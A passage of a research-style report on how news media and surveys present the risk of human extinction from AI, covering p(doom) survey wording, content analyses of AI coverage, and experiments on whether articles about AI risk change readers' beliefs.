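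The wording is a more serious problem. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI of any kind, yet its median estimate was twice as high. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, or that people judge a specific story more probable because it resembles what they expect. The same gap appeared in 2023 with many more answers, which makes chance less likely. In 2023, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question. The talk used the question with the highest median.

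A later television interview with Harris and Raskin was closer to the survey than the talk was. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, the presenter Lester Holt told viewers that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the question about extremely bad outcomes, to which 48% of respondents in 2022 gave a chance of at least 10%. Holt left out the assumption that such machines would exist and the 25% of respondents who put the chance at zero.

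News stories about the 2023 survey made different mistakes. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of a very wide range of answers as the whole field's view. Its first sentence said that AI might "become uncontrollable", but the median answer to the question about control was 10%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called the 5% a mean, when the mean was 16.2%, which made researchers look less worried than they were.

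Some of the simplification began with AI Impacts itself. Its post *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* labelled the answers to the extinction questions "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", which treats many people's guesses as a single estimate. The group was more careful elsewhere. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warned that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. The *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, acknowledged that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary because many respondents may have had other catastrophes in mind.

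Headlines about extinction left out much of what the researchers thought. In 2023, 68% of those surveyed considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of those asked about public concerns over AI, 55% said these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research. Many respondents therefore took the risk seriously but thought other people worried about it for the wrong reasons.

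### Who answers the survey

Some researchers objected to the survey as well as to the reporting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction, and he did not believe most respondents were analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. The article also noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations connected with effective altruism.

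If people like Dietterich refuse more often than people who fear extinction, the published figures will be too high. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that the effect must be small. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median of 5% as everyone else.

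This is good evidence that worried activists did not produce the 5%. It doesn't answer Dietterich's other objection, since people who have hardly thought about a question probably haven't analysed it carefully.

Selection can matter a great deal when people choose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a similar question before it began. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. The audience answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of writing a number, but the main difference was probably that people who attend an event on extinction are already interested in the subject. A reporter who described that audience as "people at Harvard" would badly mislead readers.

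### Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a scientist who then led the Allen Institute for AI, introduced a distortion in the opposite direction. He was annoyed by coverage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought Bostrom's surveys of experts were misleading, so he ran his own, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes. He asked 193 AAAI fellows when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 (41%) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

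Etzioni called anything beyond 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article in *MIT Technology Review* was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his survey respondents about a threat. Russell was one of those respondents and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as unworried. They noted that the same answers would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They also pointed out, as Muehlhauser had in 2014, that Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close.

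Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, but their own figure can also mislead. They wrote that more than half of the respondents in Bostrom's survey of highly cited researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Because the figure combines these two outcomes, it doesn't show how many respondents feared extinction.

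In a reply dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not withdraw his conclusion. A week later, Nature World News (2016) reported that more than 60% of his respondents did not expect superintelligence "in the foreseeable future", and explained that this meant more than 25 years. The site had repeated Etzioni's interpretation accurately, so the reporter would have had to check the survey question, not just his article, to find the mistake.

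### How a p(doom) sounds to outsiders

A reporter can quote a p(doom) correctly, with its outcome and assumptions, and still mislead readers about what kind of number it is. An airline's accident rate comes from counting. If 100 out of 1,000 flights crashed, everyone who counted would get 10%, and more flights would make the figure more precise. There are no past cases of superintelligence to count, so a researcher who says 10% is describing how confident they are after thinking about the arguments, and another researcher with the same information can reach a very different number.

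*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The two disagree about arguments, and no measurement available today could settle it.

The plane comparison in Harris and Raskin's talk hides this difference. It suggests that the engineers have tested the plane and found a fault, and that the passengers are about to board. The researchers in the survey were estimating the danger of machines that did not exist, and most versions of the question gave no date. Most of the researchers were also not building such machines, unlike the engineers, who had built the plane.

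Readers can also easily confuse estimates of different outcomes. The Axios article that compared a p(doom) to a warning from Boeing listed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction near Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Things could go very badly without extinction, so Amodei could give the higher number even if he thinks extinction is less likely than Hinton does.

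People's estimates can also change with the form of the question. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answer as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

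Grace doubts that AI researchers would change their answers so much. She says she knows of only one case of the effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. But the experiment suggests that the percentage a member of the public gives may be a poor guide to how worried they are.

Researchers may not fully believe the risk estimates they give in surveys. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, discussed the common view that machine learning researchers seem far too calm for people who see a 10% chance of catastrophe. One commenter doubted that the survey answers were considered judgements that people would act on. Alternatively, researchers may believe the figure but think that their own work makes no difference, or that stopping would leave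 the field to others.

A p(doom) is still meaningful. People often base important decisions on judgement, as when a doctor recommends surgery for a patient whose condition is too rare for good statistics. Patients can understand such advice if the doctor explains that it is a judgement and that other doctors disagree. A news story could likewise explain in one sentence that a p(doom) is a judgement and that other experts disagree.

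### From health findings to philosophical arguments

Sumner and colleagues compared health papers with later texts about them, without judging whether the papers were right. The same method would work for a philosophical argument such as Bostrom's book on superintelligence, even though the book has no result of the kind a study of wine and cancer has. A coder could rank "could cause extinction" below "probably would unless someone prevents it" and "will cause extinction", then check which version appears in the book, the publisher's announcement and the headline.

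The method could not show whether the stronger version is wrong. Sumner and colleagues assumed that pressure to publish already pushes scientists to claim as much as their data allow, so a press release that claims more has probably gone too far. This assumption is reasonable for medical journals, but in the debate over superintelligence, some serious authors make much stronger claims than others on the same evidence. A reporter who makes Bostrom sound as certain as Yudkowsky has misreported Bostrom, even though Yudkowsky would consider the stronger claim more accurate.

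Leaving out a qualification can also damage an argument more than a finding. Readers of a story about chocolate still learn that people who ate more of it had less heart disease, even if the story omits the caveat that the study cannot show cause. But if a story about Bostrom omits the condition that nobody solves the control problem, it turns his warning about what to prevent into a prediction of what will happen. Encouragingly, research on caveats suggests that reporters will often include a condition if the announcement states it clearly.

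The finding that exaggeration usually starts before the newsroom applies less well to coverage of long-run AI scenarios. It fits the Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release, which had a more dramatic headline than the statement it announced, but not the 2015 open letter, a mild document that reporters embellished with references to murderous machines. Jacob Coxon's September 2026 resignation post reached millions of people directly, so no press officer or reporter could have distorted it for those who read the post itself.

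Calling an independent expert may also help less than it does in health reporting. A statistician can tell a health reporter that a study doesn't show causation, and most other statisticians would agree. A reporter covering superintelligence gets another opinion, and the story will read very differently depending on whether they call Yampolskiy or LeCun.

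## What news coverage of AI has said and whom it quotes

Anyone can find headlines to support critics who assume there is a lot of extinction coverage and call it a distraction, or people who assume there is too little and want a louder warning. *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis on AI coverage, begins with alarming examples such as CNN's "Robots: Our New Overlords". But in its random sample of American stories, about two-thirds presented AI as a source of social progress, and only a third as a danger that might get out of hand.

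### How a content analysis works

For a content analysis, researchers choose the outlets, dates and search words, then take either every matching story or a random selection. Obozintsev searched a news archive for stories from 2007 to 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. The search found 632, and Obozintsev randomly selected a tenth from each outlet. More than half of the resulting 64 came from the *New York Times*. Obozintsev had also planned to include Fox News and MSNBC, the two most partisan cable channels, but the archive returned no stories from either.

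Next, the researchers write a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for assigning stories to them. For categories, Obozintsev used eight frames that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet had developed for science news. "Social progress" covers stories about benefits to society, and "Pandora's box" covers stories about a technology's dangers, especially the danger that it might escape control. One story could contain several frames.

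A second person then codes some of the same stories, to check that the categories don't depend on one reader's judgement. The percentage on which the two coders agree can be misleading. Suppose each coder marks one story in ten, entirely at random. They will still agree on 82% of stories, mostly because both leave the same ones unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

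A kappa of 0 means the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. In the example, 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5. Obozintsev's coders agreed on more than 80% of stories about the Pandora's box frame, but the kappa was low, and Obozintsev acknowledged that chance might explain the agreement. The second coder read only a fifth of the sample, or about 13 stories, so one or two disagreements made a large difference to the kappa.

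Tens of thousands of articles are too many for two people to read, so researchers increasingly use language models to categorise them. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms that articles reported. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a measure similar to kappa. GPT-4o then sorted the same summaries, and the researchers compared its answers with their own.

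GPT-4o did much worse than the second human, with an average F1 score of 0.60 out of 1. This score combines precision (the share of items placed in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of a category's items that the model finds). The model put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. Many of the other mismatches were defensible, because a harm can fit more than one category. The researchers kept only the six broad categories in which recall was at least 0.7.

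Errors of this kind can largely cancel out in a total, because false alarms offset missed cases. If a model finds 70% of the true cases and 65% of the cases it flags are correct, its total is only about 8% too high. An automated count can therefore give a fair idea of how common a subject is, even though the model's label for any particular article is unreliable.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz (2017) tracked keywords and tone in thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports that their study documented growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as health care. *Times* readers were therefore meeting the idea of uncontrollable AI well before ChatGPT, although it may still have taken up little of the coverage.

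In Obozintsev's sample, 43 of the 64 stories (67%, misprinted as 57% in the thesis) used the social progress frame. The Pandora's box frame appeared in 21 stories, and 20 described a contest between companies or countries to lead in AI. Only eight discussed ethics. The four outlets did not differ significantly. However, the sample included only six CNN segments and eight *USA Today* stories, so only a very large difference would have been significant.

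Not all of the Pandora's box stories were about long-run scenarios. One quoted Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war, and another reported specialists' fear that automated weapons would become harder to control. The share of stories about superintelligence or extinction was therefore probably well below a third.

Obozintsev also counted references to fictional AI and found them in nine of the 64 stories. Bostrom's defenders were right that some reporters replaced his argument with evil robots, but most AI stories didn't mention fictional AI. The *Terminator* films usually came up in stories about autonomous weapons, where killer robots are relevant, while HAL came up in stories about machines that sound like people or may surpass them. German coverage may have been similar, judging by the title of a 2022 report on it by Kieslich and colleagues,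 *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*.

### Industry voices

The best-known evidence on who shapes AI news is *An industry-led debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen. They concluded that industry led the discussion, and they thought it would be richer if reporters included more activists, academics, charities and ordinary citizens.

This partly supports the critics who say that executives dominate the debate, but it does not show that executives supplied the warnings of extinction. Obozintsev noted that alarming stories from those years often quoted Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. Musk had companies that used AI, but Hawking had no product to sell. All three were famous, but none was an AI specialist. Reporters also tended to choose their darkest remarks, though Musk, for example, told *Fortune* in 2017 that he was not advocating a halt to AI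 and saw great benefits in it.

The large counts published since then sort articles by subject and do not record who was speaking, so a warning of extinction from an AI company's chief executive counts the same as one from a critic of the company. Researchers therefore cannot use these counts to test the claim that talk of extinction is mainly corporate publicity. For that, a coder would have to record the employer of everyone quoted on the subject and whether they thought the danger was real.

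### How often the news mentioned extinction, 2022 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched for English-language online news articles from January 2022 to October 2024, using 41 keywords such as "chatbot" and "driverless car". After removing company blogs and outlets without a usable political rating, they had links to 163,314 articles. They could retrieve only 42,853 of these, from 27 countries, because most of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Using GPT-4o, they identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the retrieved articles.

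The table shows how many of those 16,312 articles mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention more than one.

| Risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-image | 14.2% |
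| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI with goals opposed to human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining for rare metals | 1.9% |

Existential risks appeared in about one in fourteen of these articles. Economic risks alone appeared in a quarter, and discrimination in 13%.

The 7.2% is a share of articles about harm, not of all AI news. These are about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 that the researchers retrieved. But the category leaves out some long-run scenarios. It covers only harms, so it excludes abundance, and the researchers dropped a separate category for concentrated power because GPT-4o was bad at recognising it.

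### Countries and politics

Existential risks appeared in a slightly larger share of articles about harm in Europe (9.0%) than in North America (6.7%), and in the smallest share in Africa. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%), while left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risks more often (2.4% compared with 0.7%). Outlets near the centre reported less on almost every kind of risk than those on either side.

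Some of the more striking figures are based on very few articles. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks, the highest share of any group, and 61.5% mentioned societal risks. Three and eight articles out of thirteen would give exactly those percentages, and right-leaning outlets made up very little of the region's sample. All the articles were also in English, so the European figure is weak evidence of what people read in Polish or Italian.

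The same team's study of six countries, which compared South African and Israeli coverage of inequality, found that social, economic and environmental harms were the most common risks in coverage from the United States and South Africa. Articles in Britain, India, Australia and Israel more often reported deliberate misuse of AI, such as fraud and disinformation.

Left- and right-leaning outlets can also make opposite complaints that fall under the same category, so counting articles by category hides most of what they disagree about. Allaham and colleagues found that 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and offensive content, compared with 24.9% from left-leaning ones. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a woman arrested while eight months pregnant after facial recognition misidentified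 her. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots biased against conservatives.

The right-leaning American outlets that contributed the most articles were Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, while *Forbes* and Fox Business counted as centre-right. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, so their interest in extinction had little effect on the total.

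Earlier British studies disagree about whether an outlet's politics makes much difference to its coverage of AI. Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins, who studied British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023, found no sign of strong polarisation. Coverage may have converged once every newspaper was writing about the same product. But headlines are short, and political differences may appear only in the articles themselves.

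### Narratives and topics

Later studies look at how writers combine ideas about AI as well as which risks they mention. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American discourse about AI into four common narratives, according to views on whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and how fast it is advancing.

- **Hype:** AI is good, powerful and advancing fast.
- **Doom:** AI is bad, powerful and advancing fast.
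- **Denial:** AI is bad, works poorly and is improving slowly.
- **Normalcy:** AI is moderately useful and will spread slowly, as electricity did.

Counts of positive and negative stories put Doom and Denial together, although people in the Doom camp think AI could overpower humanity and those in the Denial camp think it barely works. Under this scheme, Doom is closer to Hype, since the two differ on only one question. This may be why warnings sometimes work as advertisements. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a call to regulate AI because superintelligence is coming may be shortened in retelling to "superintelligence is coming", which attracts investors. They point out that Sam Altman has said Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, was important in the decision to start OpenAI.

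Morris thinks the media amplify extreme and negative narratives, and that Normalcy, one of the four narratives Morris describes, gets less attention because it is moderate. But Morris did not count any articles. The main examples of the narratives are books and essays by people such as Altman and Yudkowsky, and the evidence for amplification comes from research on media in general. The four categories are useful for telling the narratives apart, but they don't measure how common Doom is in the news.

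Anthis and colleagues instead used software to find the topics. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and kept the sentences around each mention of AI. The software grouped words that appear in similar contexts, and the researchers labeled each group. They did the same with 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts.

On Twitter, one group of words, labelled "Existential Risk", included "take over", "destroy", "wipe out", "singularity" and "utopia". Hopeful and fatal versions of superintelligence evidently came up in the same conversations. The closest topic in the published selection of newspaper topics was "X-risk Campaigns", whose typical words included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". This resembles 2015, when reporters confused a campaign against killer robots with concern about superintelligence. These words do not show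 how much space either topic received, since a rare subject can still have a distinctive vocabulary.

Newspaper articles focused relatively more on components and products, such as smart speakers, while tweets focused more on social and political issues. This fits Brennen and colleagues' earlier conclusion about industry's influence on the press, this time with newspapers from many countries.

Much AI coverage is not about danger. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,773 items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news, university press releases, videos and Reddit posts. The tone was generally positive and became more so. When writers and presenters mentioned risks, they mostly meant wrong or unreliable information, and they rarely explained that a language model generates its answers instead of looking them up.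 Readers of such coverage could trust chatbots too much without forming any opinion about superintelligence.

### Why the shares differ

The published shares range from 3% to 33%, depending on what the researchers counted and which articles they divided by.

| Study | Articles | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obozintsev | 64 American stories about AI | 2007–2017 | AI as a Pandora's box | 33% |
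| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harms | January 2022–October 2024 | Existential risks | 7.2% |
| The same study | All 42,853 articles retrieved | January 2022–October 2024 | Existential risks | 2.8% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting harms | January 2022–October 2024 | Unsafe, unreliable or opaque AI, including loss of control | 14–21%, depending on the country |

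How a study codes articles affects the reported share more than where they were published. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues cover the same months and use much the same method, yet the second figure is two to three times the first. The share differs by only a little more than two percentage points between North America and Europe. The larger category includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also AI that makes mistakes or cannot explain its decisions. Citing the 21% for Israel as the share of coverage about loss of control would therefore be a serious error.

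The gap between Obozintsev's figure and the later ones is harder to explain. Chance alone doesn't explain it, because the margin of error on the 33% is about 12 points either way. The Pandora's box frame was broader, and the coders may not have applied it consistently. Obozintsev also chose stories with AI in the headline or opening, while the later keyword searches picked up articles that mentioned a chatbot in passing. Coverage itself may also have changed. After ChatGPT, newspapers ran many stories about homework, copyright and office work, so the share of stories about catastrophe could have fallen even as their number rose.

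The published figure also combines almost three years of coverage, so it doesn't show the peaks. Coverage was presumably far above the average after the extinction statement of May 2023. Both samples end in October 2024, so they can't show what share of AI news concerned extinction in September 2026, when a resignation post about superintelligence was a national story.

### A small share that people may remember

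Long-run scenarios did not dominate the news up to late 2024. Present harms received several times as much coverage, which counts against the claim that stories about extinction had crowded them out. Critics are right that environmental damage was badly neglected, but there were too few articles on existential risk to be the main reason. Those who want more warnings can fairly point out that existential risk received only 7% of the coverage of harms, which is not much for the possible end of humanity.

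A topic that appears in a small share of articles can still reach nearly everyone. Someone who read one randomly chosen AI article a day from the 27-country sample would come across existential risk about ten times a year. The counts also treat all articles alike, so a passing mention on a little-read site counts as much as a front-page story that millions share. If Morris is right about amplification, people see more about doom than its share of articles suggests.

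Some evidence suggests that the idea of AI as a threat stays with people. Obozintsev had 176 American students read one of four versions of a newspaper article, then asked what they thought of when they heard about AI. Whichever version they had read, most described a threat to humanity, often with robots taking over. News stories may have given them this idea, but films may have too, since several students named *The Terminator*.

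## Whether reading or watching changes beliefs

Counting articles cannot show whether any of them changed a reader's mind. Most studies that test this find that a single article, video or argument changes opinions slightly. The largest effects are the hardest to trust because they come from studies without a comparison group.

### One sentence and one picture

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly gave each person a hopeful sentence (AI can make people safer and solve many problems), an alarming one (AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity"), both, or neither. Most people also saw pictures of either Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers*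 films. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant strong support for AI.

People who read neither sentence scored 2.50 on average. Those who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, those who read the alarming one 2.41, and those who read both 2.55. Only the difference between the hopeful and alarming groups, 0.17 standard deviations, was statistically significant. If one person were picked at random from each of those two groups, the one who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

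Neither sentence clearly changed people's views. Biały and colleagues later overstated the result, writing in their review that exposure to the risk framing reduced support. Bingaman's team had predicted that effect but did not find it.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, though critics who object to a Terminator on every AI story might have expected it to turn people against the technology. Support was lowest (2.22) when the film machines accompanied the alarming sentence, and highest (2.70) when the voice assistants accompanied the hopeful one. That gap exaggerates the effect because it compares the two most extreme groups out of sixteen. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest. But the extremes fell where picture and text matched, so a menacing image may well strengthen a menacing story. The survey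 measured support for AI, so it does not show whether anyone came to think extinction more likely.

### News articles about AI

Two German experiments from August 2025 used longer texts. In the first, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people read a short news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed the benefits, and the other stressed uncertainty, possible harm and the question of who would be accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article presented the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

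When the article described the chatbot plainly, readers of the hopeful version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than readers of the worrying one. The published coefficients imply almost no difference (0.03 points) when the article made the chatbot sound human, and a tiny difference in the opposite direction when it made the chatbot sound like a machine. The average across all three descriptions is about 0.14 points. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that making the chatbot sound like either a human or a machine may have reassured people who were reading about risks.

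In the second experiment, 868 other people read either a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then asked a chatbot about a different subject, devices that connect brains to computers. The article they read made no clear difference to how much they trusted the chatbot. The worrying article made people more afraid, and fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly less, but this indirect effect lowered trust by only about a twentieth of a point.

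The two experiments cannot show that using a chatbot cancels the effect of reading about AI, because they used different articles and different participants. Neither had a group that read a neutral article, so we don't know whether the hopeful version raised trust or the worrying one lowered it. What people already thought mattered more than either version. In the first experiment, each extra point on a seven-point index of attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it was associated with 0.76 points more trust.

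An American experiment from 2024 seems to show a much larger effect. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 people read three paragraphs of science news, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI in each field, and half about other research. The AI group trusted what they read less, by 0.23 standard deviations for medicine, 0.75 for language and 1.22 for dating.

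But the two groups were judging different things. For the topic of dating, one group read about romance with chatbots such as Replika, and the other read about the brain chemistry of love. People evidently find the chemistry more trustworthy. The experiment does not show that reading about AI made anyone trust it less than before, although the paper's title could give that impression.

### Articles about catastrophe

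None of those articles was about human extinction. The best-designed test of articles about extinction is an Oxford master's dissertation, whose author posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read articles explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read none of the articles.

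The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third as large as in the group that read nothing. Each group had about 300 people, so roughly 27 chose "extremely high" after reading the article, compared with 6 who read nothing. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, though more than 90% of the article's readers still chose a lower rating.

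All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, but its lead over the others could be due to chance. The frightening article most increased support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles also said they were somewhat more likely to look for information or talk about the risks.

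Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people protect themselves from messages about death by rejecting them. Consistent with this, readers found the frightening article less credible than the others. But the article still raised their sense of danger, as Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines had.

Johanna tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and therefore advises caution. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain why one did better.

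### Asking the same people twice

A cheaper method is to question people before and after showing them something. But people often change their answers for no apparent reason. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* indicates how often. The group asked Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short texts and answered again.

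In the main round of about 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their answer and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Two of the ten real arguments were less effective than the decoy at raising people's estimates, and participants rated the decoy the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant gave a real argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. Many of the answers probably reflected politeness or noise.

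People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, because it is hard to select the same number twice.

In a small first round, the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. The numbers are tiny, and the group calls the project a "small and scrappy poll". But if the pattern is real, a news story that explains Bostrom's argument fairly and then quotes a sceptic could leave readers less worried than before they read it.

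Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds produces much bigger numbers. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Such answers may overstate the change, because most people who have just read a warning know which answer its author wants.

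### Fifty people at a time

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, reported far larger changes than AI Impacts did. Its first study recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people online, in ten groups of 50. Each group read or watched one item, such as a Vox article, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Before and after, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

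The study found increased "awareness" in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the group, and in 40% on average. This is the share who added AI to their list of possible causes of human extinction or moved it higher, not the share who came to think extinction more likely. Someone who has just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will naturally think of AI when asked to name possible causes of extinction, so the measure may reflect memory more than belief.

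Groups of 50 also give imprecise results. If 45% of such a group respond, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 31% to 59%. Even if all ten items worked equally well, chance would typically spread the results over about 21 points. The actual spread was 38 points, so some items probably did work better than others, but the groups are too small to rank them.

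The more serious problem is that the study had no comparison group, because every participant saw a warning about AI. It counted upward moves as successes and ignored downward ones, so people changing their answers at random would still produce some successes. In the AI Impacts test, 15% lowered their estimates after reading a text meant to raise them, and perhaps as many raised theirs at random. If the same happened here, the 40% would shrink to about 25%. This correction is crude, because people's lists of three dangers may vary less at random than their percentage estimates.

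Averages are a better guide, since random rises and falls cancel out. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the change that AI Impacts found. Whole articles and videos may well persuade better than a short argument, but participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. A few people can also shift an average a lot. The same rise would occur if one participant in ten went from 10% to 78% and nobody else changed their estimate.

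In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. The table shows six of the items.

| Item | Share who added AI to their list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate, in percentage points | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
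| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The group concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with just under 60% for Fox News. But each outlet supplied different material, so the effect of trust can't be separated from the effect of the content. The seventh item, by Barten and Yampolskiy, was also a *Time* article, but it raised the average estimate by only about 4 points. Readers presumably trusted the magazine equally both times. A proper test of trust would have to show people the same video under different logos.

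A longer exposure produced a clearer shift, though this study also had no comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who attended an hour-long event at Harvard with Nate Soares. He spoke for 13 minutes, a physicist raised objections with him for 35, and the audience asked questions. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them, a split very unlikely to result from random changes in their answers.

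Some of the change may still have come from social pressure, since people had just spent an hour in a room with the author. Soares also co-wrote the paper. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the measured change is too large. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, while nine of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs.

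### Famous names and a real incident

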